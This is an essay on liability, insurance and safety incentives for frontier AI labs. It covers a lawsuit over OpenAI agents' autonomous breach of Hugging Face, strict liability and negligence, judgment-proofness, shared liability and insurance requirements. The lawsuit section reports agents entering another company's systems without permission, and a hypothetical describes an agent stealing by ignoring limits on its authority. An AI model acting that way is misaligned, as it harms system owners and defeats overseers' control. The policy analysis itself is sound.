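Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It filed the suit on September 29, the day after the news that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. The suit therefore did not prompt the shelving, though OpenAI had had more than two months to expect one. LASST claims that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the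 suit completely without merit.

LASST says OpenAI broke California's computer-access law, which forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission. It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Because that law does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026). LASST also alleges that OpenAI weakened its safeguards for the test and supervised the agents poorly (BusinessToday, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

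Hugging Face has a more obvious claim than LASST. The computer-access law lets the owner of a system sue for its losses, which could help a company whose purely financial loss falls outside negligence law. But Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach and is not part of the suit. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's claim might be enough to let the case proceed.

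LASST is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not let private plaintiffs win damages. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission and requiring changes to what it calls unsafe development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. If LASST won, OpenAI might have to change how it tests models before release, an effect that an expected-damages calculation would leave out.

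Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did, BusinessToday reports. In September Anthropic's leaders urged the whole industry to slow down, and Altman supported them. But in thezvi, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down alone. He finds that the reason is competition, because Anthropic plans to use AI to improve its own AI and claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

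### When a rival might release first

A lab that waits while its rivals release can lose customers as well as a few weeks of extra sales. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's. He expects growth to recover quickly after the release of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. If he is right, customers return almost as fast as they leave, and a short delay is less costly than labs may fear.

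Suppose, though, that a rival's head start costs the waiting lab 1 percent of its revenue for a year, or about $667 million at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Adding the $256 million cost of the delay, a lab that waits while its rival releases would lose about $922 million. Suppose also that waiting cuts the chance of a $10 billion judgment by 5 percentage points, which lowers the lab's expected liability by $500 million. The table shows the lab's gain or loss compared with both labs releasing now, assuming that a lab that releases first wins the customers its rival loses.

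| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | +$244 million | −$422 million |
| Lab releases now | +$667 million | $0 |

The lab does better by releasing now, whether its rival releases or waits. The rival faces the same choice, so both release, although each would be $244 million better off if both waited.

Applying the same liability rule to both labs doesn't solve this problem by itself. Each lab can still gain by going first, and it will wait only if waiting saves it more than $922 million in expected damages. If waiting cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, the judgment would have to exceed $18.4 billion. With a judgment that large, a common rule leads both labs to wait. Neither loses customers to the other, and the delay costs each only $256 million. If only one lab faced the rule, it would wait while customers moved to a rival with less reason to be careful.

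A common liability rule is hard to enforce across borders. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts it is practical. He also describes competitive pressure that no liability rule would capture. In his example, Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese labs learn from them. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that hurts someone. The victim might be able to sue OpenAI but could not plausibly hold Meta liable.

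Labs could instead agree to wait, but an agreement between competitors to delay their products might break antitrust law. Weil suggests that exemptions may be warranted. Users have already brought a proposed class action against the leading AI companies, alleging that the companies' collaboration violates antitrust law. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). A liability rule can encourage every lab to wait without an agreement.

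Rushing to beat a rival can also hurt a lab in court. In June 2026, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law, blaming suicides and other harms on the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". Adam Raine's family makes a similar claim about the launch of GPT-4o. A jury could treat a rushed launch as careless, so a lab that moves up a launch to win customers raises its expected damages.

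## What happens when the harm exceeds what the lab can pay?

A company that causes a large enough disaster will go bankrupt before it has paid its victims in full. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. If a lab worth $5 billion causes $200 billion in harm, its shareholders lose $5 billion and the victims bear the other $195 billion. A lab that looks only at its own losses will set its safety budget as if the disaster would do only $5 billion in harm.

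### How much a lab must have at stake

Ramakrishnan compares three safety regimes for a lab with a 2 percent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The basic regime costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1 percent, the advanced regime costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and the comprehensive regime costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent. The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability a lab with only $5 billion to lose chooses the basic one.

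A richer lab would choose a more expensive regime. The advanced regime costs $40 million more than the basic one and cuts the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Half a percent of $8 billion is $40 million, so the advanced regime becomes the cheapest choice for a lab with more than $8 billion at stake. The comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and cuts the chance by another 0.4 percentage points, which is worthwhile for a lab with more than $37.5 billion at stake. A lab with less than $1 billion at stake would not buy even the basic regime.

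The table gives the cost of each regime plus the lab's expected loss under strict liability.

| Lab has at stake | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million | Basic |
| $20 billion | $210 million | $150 million | $220 million | Advanced |
| $130 billion | $1,310 million | $700 million | $330 million | Comprehensive |
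| $200 billion or more | $2,010 million | $1,050 million | $400 million | Comprehensive |

A lab with $130 billion would choose the safest regime even though it could not pay for the whole disaster. The thresholds rise if the disaster is rarer and larger. Suppose it would cost $2 trillion and is a tenth as likely under each regime. Society's expected loss is unchanged, but a lab needs more than $80 billion at stake to choose the advanced regime and more than $375 billion to choose the comprehensive one.

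Bankruptcy is a bigger problem for precautions that limit the size of a disaster. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a lab with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage with the less profitable release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the lab loses everything in either catastrophe, so it chooses the more profitable release. A limit on how many computer networks an agent can reach at once might prevent $4 trillion in damage without saving the lab any money.

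### What the leading labs have to lose

The leading labs are now much richer than the one in Ramakrishnan's example. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, 2026 (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). At the end of June, only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves (Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026)).

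Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November. It expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and it raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to six technology companies. With the September figure, that makes about $237 billion, before subtracting anything spent since September. This is more than the total loss in the three-regime example. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares.

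OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price in June.

All three companies are far above the $37.5 billion threshold. In the version with a rarer, $2 trillion disaster, Anthropic would choose the advanced regime if it counted only its $237 billion in cash as what it could lose, and the comprehensive regime if it counted its $1.5 trillion market value.

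Market value is the better measure of what shareholders could lose. A lab with good prospects can sell new shares to pay a judgment, which leaves existing shareholders owning less of the company. A catastrophe would make investors less willing to buy those shares, but if the share price collapses, existing shareholders lose that value as well, even though none of it goes to the victims.

If Anthropic went bankrupt, the victims might recover much less than its cash, because suppliers could claim for broken contracts and would generally share what was left with the victims. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It can cancel some of these contracts, including a lease with SpaceX that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).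 Suppose the suppliers claimed $300 billion, the victims claimed $200 billion and Anthropic had $237 billion. Everyone would receive about 47 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get about $95 billion.

### Disasters that no lab could pay for

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. Anthropic could pay for a disaster the size of Katrina out of its cash, but a pandemic on the scale of Covid would cost more than ten times what the whole company was worth at its offer price. At $10 million per death, roughly the value US regulators use, $1.5 trillion would cover 150,000 deaths. Courts usually award less than that for a death, so the money might cover more.

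Smaller developers can be unable to pay damages even for much smaller accidents. A rich company's subsidiary can be in the same position, because a parent company generally doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts. A large company could therefore limit its losses by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money, although victims could still sue the parent for its own negligence.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, which he took to be about the most insurance any company can buy. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought the bill might bankrupt many of the startups, possibly including OpenAI, but that Anthropic might be able to raise more money. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have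 several times $20 billion. Trout did not consider whether any of these companies could pay for a $200 billion disaster, or for a pandemic, which would cost even more.

Trout used to argue that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay for all the harm they might cause, was the main thing distorting AI companies' incentives. To his surprise, he now thinks that other pressures, including the race for customers and founders' overconfidence, matter at least as much. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Even if he is right, this is weak evidence that money doesn't motivate them, because their companies are each worth more than $1 trillion and a bankruptcy would already mean losing more than $80 billion.

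### Why negligence can work where strict liability fails

A negligence rule can make a lab careful even if the lab couldn't pay for the disaster. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, a lab that adopts it owes nothing after a catastrophe. The advanced regime is then cheaper than the basic one for any lab with more than $4 billion at stake, compared with $8 billion under strict liability. If the court required the comprehensive regime, the threshold would be $30 billion instead of $37.5 billion. Shavell described this advantage of negligence in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

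Negligence liability can also give a lab a reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose the lab choosing between the $1 trillion and $5 trillion risks has $500 billion. If a jury would certainly hold it liable, either release has an expected cost of $5 billion. If the safer release lowered the chance of being held liable to 90 percent, the lab would save $500 million on average. Ramakrishnan concludes that, with so much at stake, even a modest reduction in the chance of liability is a significant incentive.

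A small improvement may not be enough for a smaller lab. The lab with $5 billion would move from the basic to the advanced regime only if doing so cut its chance of being held liable from 100 percent to below 40 percent. After a $200 billion disaster, jurors may find it hard to believe the lab's precautions were adequate. If they would blame the lab whatever it did, negligence has the same weakness as strict liability. If they decide the lab was careful, the victims get nothing, even if the lab could pay.

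Ramakrishnan's argument is now most relevant to smaller developers and to disasters costing trillions of dollars. In his $200 billion example, strict liability would already lead a lab as rich as Anthropic to choose the comprehensive regime.

### When a lab is close to bankruptcy

A lab that is about to fail may take risks that a healthy lab would refuse. Suppose it has $5 billion in assets and $6 billion in bills due next year. If it releases nothing new, it will go bankrupt and its shareholders will get nothing. A rushed release has a 20 percent chance of earning $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of causing $50 billion in harm. Otherwise it earns nothing. If the release succeeds, the shareholders have $9 billion left after the bills, so the release is worth an average of $1.8 billion to them. An accident would leave them no worse off than releasing nothing.

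A lab with $50 billion in assets and the same bills would not release the model. The release would earn it an average of $2 billion, but a 10 percent chance of losing the remaining $44 billion would cost it $4.4 billion on average.

The leading labs aren't close to bankruptcy, but they have made large commitments that depend on rapid growth. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on computing power. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. OpenAI has about $750 billion in computing commitments through the end of the decade. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast for the quarter. If demand for AI fell, the labs' valuations could drop quickly while many of their bills remained. The labs would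 then be under more pressure to release new models and have less to lose from a lawsuit.

Executives may still be careful because they want to protect their reputations or avoid hurting people. When Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, whatever the business pressure. He made that promise when the company had plenty of money, so it is weak evidence of what he would do if the company were about to fail. Trout notes that the hope of a government bailout could also encourage risk-taking.

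### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil discusses harms that are "practically non-compensable", including human extinction, a collapse of the legal system, and losses too large for any company or insurer to cover. He wants courts to make labs pay for the risk of such a disaster before it happens. Under his proposal, if a model caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the jury would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

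Weil imagines a release that carried a 0.01 percent risk of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million risk of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second, with eight billion people alive, $80 billion. If a jury thought extinction was ten times less likely, the total would fall from $81 billion to $9 billion. The award therefore depends mostly on the probability of extinction, which experts disagree about deeply.

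Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, and that their estimates only need to be roughly right on average. A lab is deterred by the amount it expects to pay, so juries that guess too high can offset those that guess too low. But if most jurors dismiss extinction as science fiction, labs would expect to pay too little to be adequately deterred.

The proposal also depends on how often smaller accidents happen. Suppose a release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the lab expects two smaller accidents that reveal the danger, courts can charge it $5 billion for each. If there is only a 1 percent chance of one such accident, the charge would have to be $1 trillion, which would bankrupt most labs before they paid the full amount.

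Labs might also prevent the warning incidents without reducing the larger danger. For example, an agent might sometimes steal small sums because it ignores limits on its authority. A $5 million payment filter would stop the thefts, but making the agent respect those limits would cost $100 million. If each theft could bring a billion-dollar punitive award, the lab would have a strong reason to install the filter but no extra reason to pay for the repair. The agent might later ignore a more important limit, and nobody would have had a warning because the filter had stopped the thefts.

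Weil proposes setting punitive damages according to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. In this example, the lab would pay little extra for the thefts, because the cheapest way to stop them does nothing about the larger danger. That removes the reward for hiding the warning, but it also gives the lab little reason to pay for the repair. The proposal works best when the same precaution prevents both harms.

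Constitutional limits are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensatory award. Ten years earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, it had upheld a $10 million punitive award over a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. That decision supports Weil's proposal. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury cannot use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill would not be parties to a lawsuit over a near miss. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not these constitutional limits.

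Courts would also need to decide which harms are too large for ordinary damages. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually cover at most around $10 billion, though his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for a lab that showed it could buy more insurance. The threshold should also take into account the lab's own money. Anthropic could pay a $50 billion judgment from its cash, so if it had also paid punitive damages in advance for the risk of that harm, it could pay twice for the same harm.

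### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when one lab causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier labs should pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability. It resembles the funds through which US insurers cover a failed insurer's policyholders. Each lab's share would depend on its estimated risk, under a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

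The arrangement would give labs a reason to monitor one another. Suppose that if the lab with $5 billion caused the $200 billion disaster, a rival would have to pay a fifth of the remaining $195 billion, or $39 billion. Moving the smaller lab from the basic to the comprehensive regime would cost $190 million and reduce the rival's expected bill by $351 million. Even if the rival paid for the entire upgrade, it would have an expected net saving of $161 million.

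Friedman expects labs to share safety tools, agree on common practices and perhaps set up a joint insurance fund. Labs currently have too little reason to develop safety tools that competitors can easily copy, but under his scheme a lab would benefit from the copying. He suggests an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such cooperation is legal. But every lab would benefit from the smaller lab's upgrade, so each might wait for another to pay for it. The smaller lab might also put off buying precautions, hoping its rivals would buy them.

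One objection is that labs will be less careful if their competitors pay for their accidents. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the lab that caused the disaster spend everything it has before the others pay anything. That lab would lose as much as it does under the present system, so the scheme would give it no new reason to be careless. He also argues that if labs feared their rivals were becoming reckless, they would watch them more closely.

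But he worries about bankrupting a lab that is close to an important safety discovery, or whose staff and technology might go to a less careful company. He therefore considers making the others contribute earlier, perhaps through loans the lab would have to repay. An exception for valuable labs could weaken the incentive to be careful, because every large lab would have a reason to claim it was too important to fail.

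The formula also has a weakness, because computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a lab is and not how careful it is. A lab that doubled its safety spending would still owe the same share, and even an unusually careful lab would owe more if it grew quickly. To reward care, the formula would have to include the quality of a lab's safeguards, which is much harder to measure.

A careful lab could also go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake, leaving the remaining labs with a larger bill. State insurance funds reduce this danger by limiting how much each insurer pays in a year. A similar limit for AI labs would protect the careful ones but leave less money for victims. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were together worth about $4.5 trillion at their offer prices or latest funding round, which is less than a third of what the pandemic cost the United States.

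## What would an insurance requirement make a lab do?

A law could bar a lab from releasing a model, or even training one, until an insurer had agreed to pay for some of the harm the model might cause. The lab would pay the insurer a premium, and the insurer would pay the lab's victims up to a maximum called the limit. Before agreeing, the insurer would assess the risk and decide whether to offer cover, at what price and on what conditions, a process called underwriting. Because its own money would be at stake, the insurer would have a reason to question the lab's testing and security before anyone was hurt.

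### From an application to a claim

The law would first have to specify which labs need insurance, for which harms, for how much, and by when. If a lab had to prove it was insured before each release, it would need to finish its tests early enough for the insurer to review the results. If it needed insurance before training, the insurer could influence whether the training run started. A rule that applied only to public releases would give the lab another reason to keep its strongest model in-house.

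When applying for insurance, the lab would describe what the model can do, how it performed in tests, who will use it and what has gone wrong before. A lab that had skipped a test might run it to get a quote. The lab would have a reason to be honest, because an insurer can usually cancel a policy obtained with a serious misstatement. But plaintiffs might later use the same information in court. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident for this reason.

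The insurer could hire experts to look for weaknesses by attacking the model. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that this is a much cheaper way to learn about a risk than stress-testing a nuclear plant. The lab would have to decide whether to give those experts access. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted users, underwriters could not see enough of it to judge what it could do. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by the think tank CSIS, found that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

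Weil would have insurers base the premium on the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the lab plans to offer the model. An insurer that couldn't judge the risk would charge more, so a lab might save money by making its model easier for outsiders to evaluate. The insurer could also make cover conditional on, for example, defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It might also require the lab to pay the first part of any claim itself, which would leave the lab with a reason to be careful.

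Liability policies usually last a year, but labs change their products more often. Weil would have the insurer reassess the lab whenever it began a new frontier training run, found that a model had capabilities the insurer had not evaluated, or decided to publish the weights of a model it had offered only as a service. A lab that wanted to publish weights mid-year would first have to find out what its insurer would charge.

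After an accident, the insurer might contest the claim by arguing that the policy excluded this kind of harm, or that the lab had switched off a safeguard it had promised to use. The lab would therefore have a reason to keep proof that its safeguards were working. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, but customers can still lose. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction, according to CSIS. California also forbids insurers from paying punitive damages, so an insured lab would have to pay those itself.

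### What a premium discount is worth

If the annual premium is 3 percent of the policy limit, $1 billion of cover costs $30 million a year. A 30 percent discount for good controls is worth $9 million a year. A lab would save money with a control that earned this discount and cost $5 million a year to run, or with a one-off improvement that cost $20 million and kept the discount for three years.

The value of the discount depends heavily on the premium rate. Trout reports that technology companies typically pay 0.3 to 3 percent of the coverage limit for insurance against errors in their products. After talking to insurers, he expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent for cover against AI catastrophes, if they offer it at all.

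| Cover | Rate | Premium | 30 percent discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.3% | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| $1 billion | 3% | $30 million | $9 million |
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | $30 million |
| $2 billion | 10% | $200 million | $60 million |

Even the largest of these discounts is small for a leading lab. In the earlier estimate, a four-week delay cost Anthropic about $256 million, so a $9 million discount would pay for about one day of delay.

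The discount is small partly because the insurer pays nothing above the policy limit. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of what they collect in premiums. At 50 percent, a $30 million premium implies $15 million in expected claims, or a 1.5 percent chance of paying the full $1 billion. Controls that earned a 30 percent discount would cut that chance to 1.05 percent. If the accident would cause $200 billion in harm, the controls would prevent $900 million of harm on average, a hundred times the $9 million the lab would save on its premium.

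A lab that could pay the whole $200 billion and was sure to be held liable would already have a strong reason to buy those controls. They would reduce its expected payments not covered by insurance by about $896 million, and the $9 million premium discount would add 1 percent to that saving. For a lab with only $5 billion to lose, the controls would save $22.5 million, so the same discount would add 40 percent. Premiums are therefore more likely to change the decisions of smaller developers than those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

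### The power to refuse

For a rich lab, the insurer's conditions probably matter more than the premium. If the law barred releasing a model without insurance, an insurer could require a $50 million safeguard, even though no premium discount would be large enough to pay for it. The lab would accept if the alternative was losing $256 million while it looked for another insurer.

An insurer's power over a lab would be much weaker if other insurers were willing to cover it, because the lab could choose the least demanding one. An insurer also loses a premium whenever it turns a customer away. And without a legal requirement, a lab that is refused coverage can release the model uninsured.

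If only one insurer offered cover, its refusal could shut down a lab's business. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". Weil is less worried, and thinks the system is working if a lab has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for a risky practice.

Weil's answer is persuasive when an insurer has found a specific danger. But insurers also avoid risks they don't understand, and Trout notes that they particularly dislike new technologies with few past claims and little case law. In the first years of a requirement, an insurer that didn't know how to judge labs might turn down a careful one. The lab could share more evidence, but it might not know what would be enough.

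### Trout's test

Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if the insurer prevents more harm than it causes through moral hazard.

In an invented example, an uninsured lab causes an average of $100 million in harm a year. Once insured, it takes less care, and the average rises to $130 million. If the insurer's inspections and conditions prevent $50 million of that, harm falls to $80 million and the insurance makes people safer. If they prevent only $10 million, harm is $120 million and people would have been safer without the insurance.

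Trout expects insurance to do the most good where companies have the weakest reasons to be careful. He sees less need for it when a product harms its buyers, because they can take their business elsewhere. He is more worried about catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, and about each lab leaving the others to pay for safety research.

An insurer that covered the whole industry could fund research that no lab would pay for alone. If a $10 million project would cut expected claims by $4 million at each of five labs, it would cost any one lab more than it saved, but an insurer covering all five would save $20 million in claims.

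The effect of required insurance also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce its losses by preventing accidents or by helping its customers avoid blame. Courts judge a lab partly by what its competitors do, so Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry might prefer to keep standards low. It would want every lab to meet the usual standard but might not want to pay for research that raised it. He therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability, at least for catastrophes. This conflicts with Ramakrishnan's view that negligence gives careful people inside a lab more influence, although Ramakrishnan is mainly describing labs that could not pay for a disaster they caused.

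Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. He did this research before he joined, and AIUC did not pay for it, but his employer would probably benefit if more AI companies bought insurance.

### Two ways to write the law

Trout compares two insurance requirements.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
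| Who must buy cover | Many AI developers and the businesses that use their models | A few frontier labs |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
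| Insuring through a subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |
| Likely insurers | Competing companies, and the largest labs' own subsidiaries | One specialised insurer for the whole group |

He expects the broad requirement to achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and mostly wait to see which claims came in. The largest companies would use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If Google's captive paid for an accident Google caused, the money would still come from Google. The captive would also have little independence, so it would be unlikely to refuse to cover a model that Google's leaders wanted to release.

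The narrow requirement would force an outside insurer to study the dangers that policies now leave out. Finding one would be difficult. Trout doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million in coverage, and suggests that the labs form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. If the labs failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects this to cost the labs more than a mutual, so the threat of it might persuade them to form one.

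The leading labs could easily afford to set up a mutual insurer from their cash reserves. If five labs each paid an annual premium of 10 percent for $2 billion of cover, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year. One full claim would use up two years of premiums, so the members would have to put in extra money at the start.

But $2 billion of cover would pay for only 1% of the damage from a $200 billion disaster, and a leading lab could pay the victims far more from its own funds. The case for the mutual therefore depends on whether it would make better decisions than the labs. Its engineers could compare safeguards across the industry, and because all the labs would share the cost of a claim, each would have a reason to stop the others from being reckless. But the labs would also own the mutual, and they might agree to be lenient with one another.

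Antitrust law would also stop the mutual from arbitrarily keeping a lab out because, as Trout notes, federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the rule against boycotts. A lab that failed an inspection might claim that its rivals were using safety as an excuse to block its release. The mutual would need clear standards to defend its decision, and those standards are still in dispute for frontier AI.

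Weil would accept a competitive insurance market if the government required enough cover and checked that insurers could pay. He concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, because neither the insurer nor the lab could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. He wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would keep some direct government oversight. He also argues that many precautions against insurable accidents, such as better containment during tests, would help prevent larger disasters. That is plausible for containment, but not for a precaution like the payment filter in the theft example.

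### Did cyber insurers make companies more secure?

Cyber insurance is the closest recent test of these ideas. At a 2012 meeting, the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market, hoping insurers would reward companies for protecting their computers. Insurers had claims data, updated their policies every year and could offer discounts for good security.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the market grew without doing much of this. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could not show whether a company had set up its defences properly. A company might truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, while leaving it off for some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so companies with better security often got no discount. Schwarcz and Wolff add that brokers and customers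 pressed insurers to keep inspections light.

Insurers did not always learn from their own claims, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Trout replies that insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have broadly agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also cites insurers' caution in the 2010s as a reason multi-factor authentication became standard. But companies had other reasons to adopt it, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed.

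Trout also points out that cyber insurers made profits in 2017, paying out only 32.4 percent of their premiums even though the NotPetya attack led to $3 billion in insured losses that year. He blames the later surge in claims on the pandemic, when criminals exploited the rushed move to working from home. The pandemic cannot explain any rise in claims in 2019, although Trout dates the jump in insurers' losses to 2020 and 2021.

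Insurers' profits are also poor evidence that insurance made anyone safer. An insurer can make money even when its customers suffer many break-ins, as long as it charges enough and doesn't cover the worst ones. A better test would compare break-ins at similar companies with and without insurance.

Trout also argues that insurance could reduce risky activity even if insurers judge safety poorly, because a premium based on size makes it more expensive for a lab to offer its models more widely. At current prices this effect would be tiny, since a $30 million premium is less than 0.05 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

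The record of cyber insurance supports Schwarcz and Wolff on a broad AI requirement. Insurers did best with a few well-known controls that they could easily check, and frontier AI has few of those. The record is weaker evidence against Trout's narrow version, because an insurer with five customers can afford to study each one. A $5 million inspection would use 2.5 percent of a lab's $200 million premium, but no insurer could spend that much on a shop that pays $10,000.

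Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require audits, tests and incident reports. These could also help insurers, who need to know how often AI accidents happen and what they cost. Trout supports reporting rules too, partly because they make it harder for insurers and labs to hide evidence.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout's preferred model is nuclear power. In the 1950s, US electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and no single insurer wanted to take on the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, clarified who would be liable after an accident and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurance companies pooled their funds in what became American Nuclear Insurers.

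Under the current arrangement, each operator has its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator has to contribute. The federal government backs both layers of coverage. Friedman's plan to make frontier labs share the cost of a catastrophe resembles the contribution required from every operator.

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator. This suggests the insurer can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, although it may be relying partly on the same information as the regulator.

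Insurers may also have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once every 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had put it at once every 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, those estimates mean one accident every four years or one every 200. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of past accidents that found the insurers' figure was closer. However, premiums also cover costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so insurers may have expected fewer accidents than the calculation implies.

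Serious safety incidents at US nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. How much they deserve is hard to know, because the regulator was inspecting the same plants and could shut them down. The nuclear case is good evidence that a specialised insurer can work alongside a strong regulator, but much weaker evidence of what an insurer could achieve without one, and US frontier labs are closer to that situation.

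AI is also harder to insure than a reactor. As CSIS points out, nuclear insurers cover roughly a hundred reactors in known places, and an accident happens at one site. A fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Reactors also change slowly, whereas a lab may replace its best model within months.

Thirty-seven authors, including staff from AIUC, insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, outlined an AI version in July 2026. Private companies would carry about $500 million of the risk, an industry fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would provide a backstop. CSIS favours preparing such a plan but waiting for better loss data before putting it into effect.

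### What labs can buy today

Companies that sell software usually have several kinds of liability insurance. General liability policies cover injuries and property damage. Technology errors and omissions policies cover customers' losses from faulty products or services, and cyber policies cover break-ins and stolen data. Few of these policies mention AI, but Trout reports that brokers expect them to pay for most AI accidents so far.

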